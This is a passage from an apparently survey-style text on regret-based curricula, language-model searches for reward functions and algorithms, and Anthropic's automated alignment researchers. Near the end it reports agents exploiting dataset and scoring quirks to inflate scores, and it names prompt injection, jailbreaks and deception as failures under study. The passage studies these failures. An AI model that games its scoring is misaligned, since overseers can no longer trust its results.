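Here Θ is the set of levels the simulator can produce. A further theorem covers tasks where every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the reward gap between the two is wider than the range of rewards within either. In these tasks, if some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, the minimax-regret policy does too.

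The formula contains no weights, so nobody has to guess how common mazes with pits will be, just as in the choice between P and T. But the guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, the teacher has access to the true regret, and the levels learners meet in deployment belong to Θ.

At the equilibrium, neither the protagonist nor the teacher and antagonist acting together can do better by changing strategy. Training often fails to reach this equilibrium. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a car-racing game in which the protagonist fell behind early and the teacher settled on simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. After five million steps the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to drive them with the same algorithm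 and training tracks. The estimated regret stayed high throughout, so the teacher had no incentive to choose different tracks.

In mazes, the teacher has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any feedback, and it tends to settle on a narrow range of designs. Mediratta and colleagues made PAIRED competitive with the best methods of the time by rewarding more varied choices and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) traces the difficulty to a feedback loop in any adaptive curriculum, in which the levels determine what the learner experiences and the learner's behaviour determines the next levels.

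Many later methods do not use a trained teacher. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, estimates the regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer for further training.

### GROOVE

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, combined level replay with Learned Policy Gradient, the update rule that Oh and colleagues had trained on toy problems. They first had to define regret for an update rule. Write V for the expected score, at the end of its lifetime, of an agent that starts from scratch in level e and learns by the rule η. Then

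$$\mathrm{Regret}(\eta,e)=V_e(\eta^{*}_e)-V_e(\eta),$$

where η*ₑ is the best rule for that particular level. Finding it would require a separate search for every level. Jackson and colleagues instead trained a second agent in the same level with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, and used

$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\mathrm{A2C}}(\eta,e)=V_e(\mathrm{A2C})-V_e(\eta).$$

"Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design" selects levels by algorithmic regret, which is high where an ordinary algorithm trains a much better agent than the learned rule does. Each estimate takes a lot of compute because it requires training two agents for a whole lifetime, whereas the regret of a single policy can be estimated by letting it play a few times. The method therefore keeps a buffer of levels instead of training a teacher to build them.

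The search runs 512 agents at once and adjusts the rule after every five updates, as Oh and colleagues did. Unlike their search, it calculates the algorithmic regret of an agent's level when the agent's lifetime ends and updates the buffer, which holds 4,000 levels. The next agent's level comes from the buffer about half the time and is otherwise random.

The levels are grid worlds containing objects that give positive or negative rewards. They vary in size, walls, starting position and episode length. The objects vary in number, position and value, and in how likely they are to reappear or end the episode. Some combinations of these settings make hard levels, such as a maze with a long route to a reward, but random sampling rarely produces them.

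Before testing the full method, Jackson and colleagues trained Learned Policy Gradient on fixed sets of levels and tested the resulting rules on four MinAtar games. Rules trained on more random levels did better, as the removal view predicts. However, rules trained on five levels that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand did better than rules trained on 64 random ones, and on Asterix they also beat rules trained on 1,024. The five levels concentrate on uncertain outcomes and on rewards that come long after the actions that earned them, so human knowledge of what makes learning hard made up for having far fewer levels.

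The researchers then used algorithmic regret to supply much of that knowledge automatically. They trained one rule to convergence, ranked 10,000 new levels by its regret on them, and trained fresh rules on the highest-ranked levels. These rules outperformed rules trained on the same number of random or handcrafted levels. The advantage over random levels shrank with larger sets, which include lower-ranked levels. With more than 64 levels, the two approaches performed about equally well across the games.

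With the full method, GROOVE scored higher than the unassisted rule on 39 Atari games, lower on 17, and tied on one. Each comparison uses averages over five runs per method, so some individual results could be luck. Results on new grid worlds show more directly where the improvement came from. The two rules did about equally well on their best half of the levels, but the unassisted rule fell short of 75% of A2C's score on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE. An adversarial curriculum should have this effect, since it concentrates on a rule's weakest levels.

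Both rules still did worse on Atari than the best hand-designed algorithms. Of four ProcGen games, GROOVE did better on two and worse on one. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for more complex training environments. They used grid worlds because these run fast enough to train a rule in three hours on a single graphics processor.

### Why exact regret did worse

A computer can calculate the best possible score in a grid world exactly, so Jackson and colleagues also ran their method with regret measured against the optimal policy. This version did worse on all four MinAtar games than the one that measured regret against A2C, although one would expect the optimal policy to be the better guide.

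Their explanation is that an optimal policy doesn't need time to learn. Suppose the best possible score in a winding maze is 1.0, but agents trained by either A2C or the learned rule score only 0.05 within their lifetimes. In a second level, the best possible score is 0.9, A2C reaches 0.8 and the learned rule reaches 0.4. Regret against the optimal policy is 0.95 in the maze and 0.5 in the second level, so the search concentrates on a maze that may be too hard for any general learning algorithm. Regret against A2C is zero in the maze and 0.4 in the second level, so the search would instead favor the second level, where the learned rule can clearly be improved.

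This result fits poorly with the theory. The formal definition of regret compares a rule with the best rule for a single level, which could simply steer every agent to that level's solution. The ideal regret is therefore close to the version that did worse. The minimax guarantee holds for this ideal regret but not for the substitute that produced the gains on Atari.

The choice of substitute also matters. Jackson and colleagues tried a random agent, an expert agent, A2C and PPO as the substitute. A2C gave the best results in all four games, and PPO came next. PPO learns less well than A2C in these grid worlds, especially the hard ones, so it misses some useful levels. Learned Policy Gradient can also represent A2C but not PPO, so the learned rule should be able to solve a level that A2C can solve.

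A designer therefore has to pick a comparison algorithm that is good, but not too good for the learned rule to match. The right choice could also change during the search. If the learned rule overtook A2C in every solvable level, algorithmic regret would be negative in those levels and zero in levels where both fail. Impossible levels would then rank highest, which is the problem regret was meant to solve. This probably didn't happen with GROOVE, which still trailed A2C in many levels, but a learned rule that did overtake A2C would need a stronger comparison algorithm.

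*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) analyses a related failure in single agents. In one example, the goal is at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze, and the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so it can only guess, for an average of 0. A policy that always chose correctly would get 1, so the regret is 1 and no training can reduce it. If regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, a perfect regret-maximizing teacher will propose only T-mazes. The agent can then satisfy the minimax-regret criterion without ever learning to solve an ordinary maze.

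One demonstration of this is a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. The agent could see the correct lever in some levels but not in others, where the stakes were ten times higher. Level replay with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on the levels with hidden answers, and it did little better than guessing even when it could see the answer.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, first finds a minimax-regret policy and sets aside the levels that determined it. It then repeats the process on levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, while keeping the agent's behavior in the earlier levels fixed. At equilibrium, each repetition keeps the original guarantee and can lower, but not raise, the worst regret in the remaining levels. An agent trained this way solved every level with a visible answer. ReMiDi requires knowing which sequences of observations each level can produce, which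 is often impractical.

Beukman and colleagues built their examples to show the problem, and they say it has seldom mattered in earlier benchmarks, partly because practical regret estimates are crude. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve. GROOVE's results with exact regret may be an early case, if much of the regret against an optimal policy could not be removed by any update rule within an agent's lifetime.

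### What the estimates measure

Most methods for single agents estimate regret without training a second agent. They use the agent's own record, for instance by subtracting its predicted score from the highest score it has achieved in that level. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles with a laser sensor. Across 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, neither estimate reliably picked out the levels it solved only some of the time. The estimate based on the highest past score rose slightly with the robot's success rate, so the robot spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

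Rutherford and colleagues instead score each level by its "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Training on high-learnability levels clearly beat the older methods on the levels where each method did worst, but average performance over all levels was similar. The score works only for tasks that an agent either completes or fails.

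They also tried a measure close to exact regret, using the failure rate and training only on solvable levels. It worked about as well as learnability, so for single agents the problem seems to be estimating regret, not regret itself. GROOVE probably got the opposite result because it trains an update rule instead of a policy. A policy can keep practising a hard level until it masters it, whereas every agent trained by an update rule starts from scratch and has a limited lifetime.

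Selecting levels by learnability can leave Goodhart effects in place, because it can exclude the levels that would expose a wrong goal. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese may fail every time in a level where the cheese is far from the corner. Regret in that level is high, but learnability is zero, so the level never enters training. Real agents usually reach the cheese by chance now and then, which may be enough for the level to be selected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a protection against wrong goals.

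Regret-based methods gave encouraging results. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels distinguished the two goals, while random sampling needed about 10%. The most flexible method, which also makes small changes to high-regret levels, worked in all three worlds when it had exact regret, even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

With estimated regret, the same method did worse than random sampling in the third world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Levels that distinguish the goals have few chests, so agents rarely got a high score there by chance. The highest past score in these levels was therefore too low, and the method underestimated their regret.

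### When the odds matter

The best behaviour sometimes depends on how common each level is, which minimizing worst-case regret lets a designer ignore. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of an agent that must choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana is correct the other 30%, for a reward of 10. The banana is the better choice, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1. But if a curriculum makes the apple correct in more than 77% of training levels, the agent should learn to choose the apple.

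The agent had to get through up to eight rooms with locked doors to reach the fruit, so a curriculum could help by starting with fewer rooms. When level replay also controlled the fruit, it kept changing the odds and did worse than random sampling. It did best when the odds were fixed at 70% and it controlled only the rooms.

Fixing the odds works less well when rare events need practice. In a second experiment, a car drove on tracks with patches of black ice that it couldn't see, which covered about 6% of the track on average. A method called SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the car learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and speed, redraws the ice according to its true odds given what the car has experienced, and calculates what would have happened, and the car learns from that result. The table shows average scores on new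 tracks.

| Ice on the test track | Random sampling | Level replay | Level replay, ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Ordinary level replay gave the car less practice on ice than random sampling would have, because scores are higher on clear tracks and so estimated regret was higher there too. One might expect an adversarial curriculum to have the opposite effect, showing the car too much ice and making it overcautious.

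SAMPLR combined good average performance with the best results on ice, but it requires the true odds, which are the weights the designer was supposed to be able to do without. Jiang and colleagues point out that designers often know these odds from data or from the rules of a game. An update rule should be less vulnerable than a policy, because each agent it trains can learn the odds in its own environment. But a rule also has built-in tendencies, such as how long its agents keep exploring, and the best tendencies depend on how often exploring helps.

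### Levels that the teacher cannot reach

None of these methods can choose a level outside Θ. When none of the generated levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments distinguished the goals, level replay had no useful levels to select. A version that edited levels could still prevent the failure if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The designer didn't have to know that the cheese's position was important, but did have to let it vary. Similarly, GROOVE can discover that long corridors are useful only because its simulator has walls.

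Adversarial choice leaves the designer with a smaller job, because listing what can vary is usually much easier than deciding how often each combination should occur. But it works badly if the fitness function is wrong. Suppose one maze in 10,000 has a bug that lets an agent collect the reward for reaching the exit ten times. With random sampling, agents would hardly ever train on that maze. But once a comparison agent finds the bug, regret there may be ten times higher than anywhere else, and a regret-maximizing search will return to the maze until its learners can exploit the bug too. The curriculum would then amplify a measurement gap that random sampling would have kept small. A designer who inspects the mazes with the highest regret could at least find the bug quickly.

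Recent work has mostly improved curricula for single agents. *TRACED* (2025) introduces a new approximation of regret and describes other methods that favour unfamiliar levels or use a generative model to produce difficult ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats exact regret as infeasible to compute in complex environments and uses learnability instead. The large-scale system most similar to GROOVE is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a network meta-trained to adapt to new tasks within a few attempts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that choosing the agent's training tasks by estimated regret gave better generalization than sampling them uniformly. A simpler filter that kept only tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent also helped.

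GREMLIN is the main project on learned update rules since GROOVE to generate its own environments, which were random games that stayed fixed once the search began. It screened those games using a hand-designed algorithm, and GROOVE's regret also relies on one. Gaspard notes that this screening may have favoured games suited to DQN, which is closely related to the screening algorithm and was the baseline in the final tests.

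Automated search may also come to design the curriculum. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates practice problems in algorithm discovery, including problems in environment design that start from Rutherford and colleagues' method. A system working on these problems could find a better way of choosing levels than regret or learnability, but someone would still have to decide which levels to test the new method on and how to score the agents it trains.

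## Language models that search for algorithms and reward functions

In DiscoRL and GROOVE, the outer loop adjusted the weights of a neural network in small steps. A language model can instead run the outer loop by writing the learned objective as code. Given a description of the task, it writes a reward function or a training algorithm. An ordinary program then trains a learner with this code and scores the learner. The model receives the score, usually with any error messages, and writes a revised version. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers use a similar loop to look for training methods.

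A language model has been trained on a lot of text about robots and learning algorithms, so even its early attempts usually make some sense, whereas random mutation starts with no information about what a task is for. Using a language model therefore saves many attempts, but it can still propose a plausible objective that is wrong.

### Rewards that sound right

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues released in 2023, began this line of work for reward functions, using the loop to write rewards for simulated robots. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, write the goal of such systems as

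$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;F\big(\pi_{\mathcal M}(r)\big).$$

Here π_𝓜(r) is the policy that reinforcement learning produces from the reward r in environment 𝓜, and F is the fitness, such as the share of attempts that succeed. Unlike the general formula for the outer loop, this one doesn't average over environments. The system runs a separate search for each task and uses the resulting reward only on that task. This avoids most of the coverage gap, but every new skill requires a new search.

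In one simulated task with a robot hand and a pair of scissors, the language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The hand learned to hold them slightly open, which earned reward at every step without achieving the goal. In another task, where two hands had to lift a pot, the model rewarded the pot's upward speed. This seems natural, but the signal was so erratic that training collapsed.

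The outer loop should reject both rewards, because the robots they train have low success rates. If it doesn't find better ones, the likely cause is too few attempts or poor revisions. Yang and colleagues blame the revisions, because language models are bad at working out which part of a reward caused a failure.

Their own method runs the trials in advance. They vary the weights of reward components across several tasks, train robots on each combination, and record how well the robots do. They use this data to map how physical quantities such as position, speed and contact force affect one another and the outcome. A language model then uses the map to write a reward for a new task in a single attempt. They report that this matches the best iterative methods on unseen hand tasks.

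This again relies on a set of training tasks, which may not cover the tasks that come later. The map should carry over to tasks with similar physics. But if it leads the language model to produce a bad reward for a new task, no trial will expose the problem before someone trains a robot on that reward.

### DiscoGen's hundred billion tasks

A system meant to find algorithms for many problems needs many problems to practice on, and the main earlier collections each held between 7 and 75. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates such problems automatically.

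In each DiscoGen task, a language model agent writes part of a machine learning algorithm, and the rest stays fixed. For example, the agent may have to write the loss function and the network for a reinforcement learning algorithm. It can run experiments on a simulated four-legged robot and on Freeway, a simplified Atari game. When the agent has finished, DiscoGen uses the same code to train new learners on a different simulated robot and on Craftax, a survival game, and scores them.

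The agent never learns which environments or datasets make up this meta-test. DiscoGen creates their code only after the search ends, and it then overwrites every file the agent was not supposed to change. The agent therefore can't raise its meta-test score by editing the scoring program.

Each task belongs to one of 14 domains, such as image classification, language modelling or predicting greenhouse gas levels. A domain has m modules that the agent may have to write, d datasets (which include environments) and b alternative versions of the surrounding code. The number of possible tasks in most domains is

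$$N=6\,b\,(2^{m}-1)\,(3^{d}-2^{d+1}+1).$$

The 6 comes from multiplying three possible goals (a high score, low energy use or speed) by two starting points (an empty module or a working one). The agent may have to write any non-empty combination of modules. Each dataset can be available during the search, reserved for the meta-test or left out. The last bracket excludes divisions that leave the search or the meta-test without data.

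Of the 99.3 billion tasks, 97.4 billion come from a single domain, in which several agents learn together. That domain has 17 environments, which can be divided in about 129 million ways. The median domain has about 60,000 tasks. All 14 domains together use just under 100 datasets and about 60 modules. Adding one dataset nearly triples a domain's task count, so the total greatly overstates how much the tasks differ.

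Goldie and colleagues offer better evidence of variety. They ranked three language models and a human-designed baseline on each task in DiscoBench, a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was about 0.4, so the tasks aren't near-copies. The pattern of correlations also changed almost completely between the datasets used in the search and those in the meta-test. Each ranking has only four entries, though, so some of that change is probably due to chance.

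The three models were GPT-OSS 120B, Devstral 2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and between a third and a half of their attempts produced no valid algorithm. A common fault was code that worked only on the datasets available during the search, for instance because it assumed a fixed data size. The researchers compared valid results using Elo ratings, a chess system that converts wins and losses to a single scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The human baseline led the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by 98 points on the search datasets and 146 in the meta-test.

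This suggests some meta-overfitting, although the weakest model, GPT-OSS, improved in the meta-test. Stronger models now exist and would probably write invalid code less often. It is harder to predict whether they would overfit less, because a model that is better at searching is also better at fitting whatever scores it receives.

### Tuning the agent that searches

DiscoGen also allows a third loop, which improves the searching agent. This loop uses the meta-test scores, so they are no longer held out, and the improved agent has to be tested on new tasks.

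In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 once in each of 30 rounds, guided by the agent's scores on both the search datasets and the meta-test. Goldie and colleagues varied the number of different tasks used, from one task repeated 30 times to a new task each round. They drew the tasks from ten domains and held out the other four. The table gives the Elo ratings on DiscoBench, with 95% intervals for the meta-test.

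| Tasks used for tuning | Ten domains: search datasets | Ten domains: meta-test | Held-out domains: search datasets | Held-out domains: meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 (940–990) | 979 | 983 (954–1011) |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 (955–1002) | 985 | 994 (966–1022) |
| 10 | 935 | 991 (967–1014) | 1031 | 1000 (973–1028) |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 (1042–1093) | 1005 | 1024 (995–1052) |

Meta-test ratings rose with the number of tuning tasks, while ratings on the search datasets showed no trend. Choosing instructions by their ratings on the search datasets in the ten domains would have led to the version tuned on five tasks, which was barely better than the one-task version in the meta-test.

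The experiment is a cleaner test of variety than DiscoRL's move from 57 to 103 environments, because the number of rounds stayed the same. As one would expect, the instructions tuned on a single task dealt mostly with scores in Breakout, a game in that task, while those tuned on 30 tasks gave general advice about research and machine learning.

However, the four versions were not equally familiar with the ten domains. Thirty random draws include nine or ten of the domains on average, five draws include only about four, and the one-task version had practiced in just one. Much of the 102-point gain could therefore come from having practiced in a domain at all.

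The four held-out domains are a fairer test of general skill, and the gain on them was 41 points, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. This gain is less certain because the intervals for one task and 30 tasks overlap. The four ratings rise with the number of tasks, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But the study appears to have tuned just one set of instructions for each number of tasks, and the intervals don't show how much the results would change if the tuning were repeated.

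So the benefit was largest in the domains the designers had listed, and smaller but probably real in others. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A stronger agent might need less of the general advice that tuning supplied, so the gains could be smaller with current models.

### What the 14 domains fix

DiscoGen randomly combines datasets and modules to make each task, but people chose those datasets and modules, the surrounding code and how each domain measures success.

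They also have to choose how to weight the tasks. If every task were equally likely, 98% of draws would come from the domain where several agents learn together. Goldie and colleagues recommend drawing a domain first and then a task within it, which gives greenhouse gas prediction, with 900 tasks, the same weight as a domain with 97 billion. That is sensible for training a generalist, but it is still a choice of p(e), and it would be a strange one for somebody who mainly wanted better language models.

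How much a meta-test reveals depends on what the datasets within a domain have in common. In DiscoBench's domain for detecting speech from brain recordings, all seven datasets come from the same person listening to Sherlock Holmes, with one chapter in each dataset. The search uses three chapters and the meta-test uses the other four. An algorithm that suited only this person's brain could pass easily, so the test checks for a sampling gap but would miss an important coverage gap. The environment design domain has a harder test, in which agents develop methods on mazes and small physics puzzles and the meta-test uses larger puzzles.

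Hidden datasets can't reveal a gap between what a test measures and what it is meant to measure. In the unlearning domain, for example, the agent writes a loss function that should make a language model forget certain information. The loss might instead teach the model to withhold the information when asked directly. If the tests use only direct questions, that loss will score well on every dataset, including the hidden ones.

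Goldie and colleagues argue that agents limited to well-defined problems and human-selected code are safer than agents that choose their own research topics. The limited scope also makes the choice of domains easier to check, because a person can read descriptions of 14 domains in an hour and notice what is missing, which nobody could do with 99 billion tasks. Goldie and colleagues also propose using regret-based curricula to choose among the tasks, which would leave the list of domains unchanged.

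### Public scores and private tests

Overfitting can also occur when a language model searches for a solution to a single problem. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 searches by four systems that use language models to improve programs. The models were DeepSeek's reasoning and chat models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have stronger successors.

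Ten of the 16 problems came from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and each had public and private tests. The search used the public score, and the researchers later ran the starting program and the best programs from the search on the private tests. These programs solve a problem directly instead of training a learner, but the test cases serve the same role as training environments.

| System | Results scored | Private score improved | Fell by up to 200 points | Fell by more than 200 points | No change |
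|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The points are on AtCoder's rating scale. Only nine of the 30 results improved on the private tests, and nine got worse. For three of the four systems, at least a third of the results got worse.

The overfitting was less uniform than it looks from the counts. The six smaller losses ranged from 1 to 69 points, which is small next to the largest gain of 2,194. Only six results changed by more than 200 points on the private tests. Three were gains and three were losses, though six cases give only a rough guide to how often a large change is a loss.

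Two of these changes were on the same problem, ahc024. OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. Both systems used the same public tests, so the choice of tests can't fully explain the difference. It could come from how the systems search, or from luck.

Luck is a serious possibility, because these searches are hard to repeat. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points where a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times at each point. The model almost never wrote the same program, and the median score was 76% of the original. A second run of ShinkaEvolve might well have done better on ahc024. The tests evidently matter too, since three of the four systems lost points on another problem, ahc027.

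The most common edit during the searches was adjusting numbers, although replacing an algorithm or making it more efficient was more likely to raise the score. On mathematical problems, the researchers used a standard statistical method to tune the numbers in programs from the middle of a search, with 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the search's final result.

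Tuned numbers can easily fit the quirks of a few test cases. If that caused the losses on the private tests, adding more public test cases would be a simple and probably effective remedy, as the removal view predicts.

### From walking to jumping

Changing the training tasks partway through a search might also improve transfer. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) tried this with agents that write reward functions. The search improves the agent rather than any single reward, much like the third loop in DiscoGen. The language model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is not among the strongest now available.

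During the search, each agent wrote rewards for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward at a set speed. A standard algorithm trained a robot on each reward, and a fixed fitness function scored its walking. One group of searches used only this task. In the other group, the researchers added tasks with an obstacle after 20 evaluations and tasks with a wider obstacle after 50. The obstacle was a corner formed by two 80-centimeter-high slabs, and the robot had no sensor that could detect it in advance.

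Each group consisted of five searches of 125 evaluations. The best agent from each search then wrote six reward functions for jumping as high as possible, a task that no search had used. The score was the greatest height the robot's torso reached, and a height above about 0.35 meters counted as a jump.

| | Same task throughout | Obstacles added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean height (standard deviation) | 0.306 m (0.128) | 0.365 m (0.053) |
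| Median height | 0.302 m | 0.361 m |
| Searches that led to a jump | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Robots trained per search | 325 | 291 |

The obstacles raised the mean by 19% and made the results more consistent. Rewards that failed to run scored zero, but these zeros probably don't explain the improvement, because the median rose by the same amount as the mean. Extra compute doesn't explain it either, since the searches with obstacles used about 11% more language model tokens but trained fewer robots, and both groups produced about 22 agents per search.

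However, the sample is small. The 30 jumping trials in each group came from only five searches, so they aren't independent. If obstacles made no difference and two of the ten searches were going to fail either way, both failures would fall in the group without obstacles 22% of the time.

The obstacle tasks changed the fitness function as well as the environment, though the researchers kept the other settings the same. The new function gave less weight to speed and more to keeping a straight course, and it penalized stopping or backing away. The improvement could come from the obstacles, the new fitness function or the gradual introduction of the tasks. A group with all the obstacle tasks from the start would have helped separate these explanations.

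With those reservations, this is encouraging evidence for the removal view. None of the added tasks involved jumping, yet the agents became better at writing rewards for it. Perhaps the obstacles eliminated agents whose methods worked only for steady walking. The designers didn't have to anticipate the final task, but they did have to think of an obstacle and decide how to score a robot that ran into it.

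### Evaluators that improve during the search

Iacob and colleagues mainly use their system to improve the evaluator together with the agents it scores. The system divides the search into periods during which the evaluator stays fixed. At the end of each period, a new evaluator can replace the old one if it does better on a reference set, such as papers that human reviewers have accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it doesn't compare scores from different evaluators.

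A programming experiment with GPT-6 Astra tried this by adding an evolving code reviewer to the usual automatic tests. The resulting agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search without the reviewer, a difference of only two tasks.

Research papers have no automatic test, so an error in the evaluator does more damage. In one experiment with the smaller model Nemotron 3 Super, an agent wrote papers for a reviewer that never changed. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to check the agent's progress. In a separate search with GPT-5.5, a reviewer trained to match human decisions accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Having the agent write about more topics would not correct these measurement gaps.

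The researchers therefore collected machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of machine-written ones. It agreed with 80% of human decisions, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from an ordinary search.

It is unclear whether this fixed the bias, because no human reviewer had judged the quality of the machine-written papers. Similar acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are of similar quality. If the machine-written papers were much worse, the final reviewer is still too lenient towards them. If some of them were good, the search rewarded reviewers for rejecting good work. Human judgements of a sample of them would show which of these errors, if either, remains.

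## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two studies on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In both, agents running on its Claude models searched for ways to train other language models. In the spring study, the agents were scored on a single kind of task, and the methods they found transferred unevenly. In the August study, the agents had to improve scores on several tests at once, and the results held up better on new tests.

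### A weak teacher and a strong student

The spring study was about weak-to-strong supervision. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. A more capable model, the student, learns from those labels. The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are, so researchers want training methods that let the student learn from the teacher without copying its mistakes.

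Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time then has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

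During the search, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Part of that score is probably luck, and that part is a sampling gap. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, all scored on the same test examples, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use for tuning. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23, because the best method also worked on other datasets.

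### Mathematics, code and a production model

The researchers tested two of the agents' strongest methods on two new tasks, judging whether math solutions were correct and whether code was correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Even the coding result was twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

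The second method relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on math, and this looks like a coverage gap.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The news site The Decoder wrote in a headline that the results had "vanished in production", which is rather strong for a trial of one method. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report describes one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried in production. The tested method uses the student's preferences between replies to correct the teacher's labels. Those preferences were too weak to help on the production data, and the researchers suspect that their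 way of measuring them was too crude.

In some runs, the agents raised their scores by exploiting regularities in the datasets or the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those runs. The researchers hadn't predicted these exploits, and the agents kept finding new ones as the old ones were patched. PGR measures only how accurate the student is, so correct answers count in full even when the teacher contributed nothing to them. Testing on different data didn't solve this problem, because some of the math and coding exploits also worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level. Anthropic concludes that people need to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

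### Ten failures with several tests each

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the August study. Each team of five agents, this time running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to reduce one alignment failure in a small open model. The ten failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

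For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, some of them separate parts of the same public test. On each benchmark they calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{trained model's score}-\text{untrained model's score}}{1-\text{untrained model's score}}.$$

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 0.32, compared with 0.55 under an ordinary average. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, it scores zero. The agents therefore had much more reason to improve their worst result than if they had been maximizing an average.

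The rules banned distillation, so the agents could not train the model on text from Claude or any other stronger model. Otherwise they could simply have passed on Claude's behavior. They also couldn't use benchmark data, since training on questions like those in an evaluation can raise the score without fixing the fault. Another instance of Claude read the code for each method before it ran. A method was also ineligible if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, grade-school math or following instructions.

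The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, the researchers then used a benchmark they had hidden from the agents and repeated the training on a larger model. Hiding the benchmark is similar to DiscoGen's separation of its search and test datasets.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | What the hidden benchmark tested | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2× |
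| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses software tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks | 1.8× |
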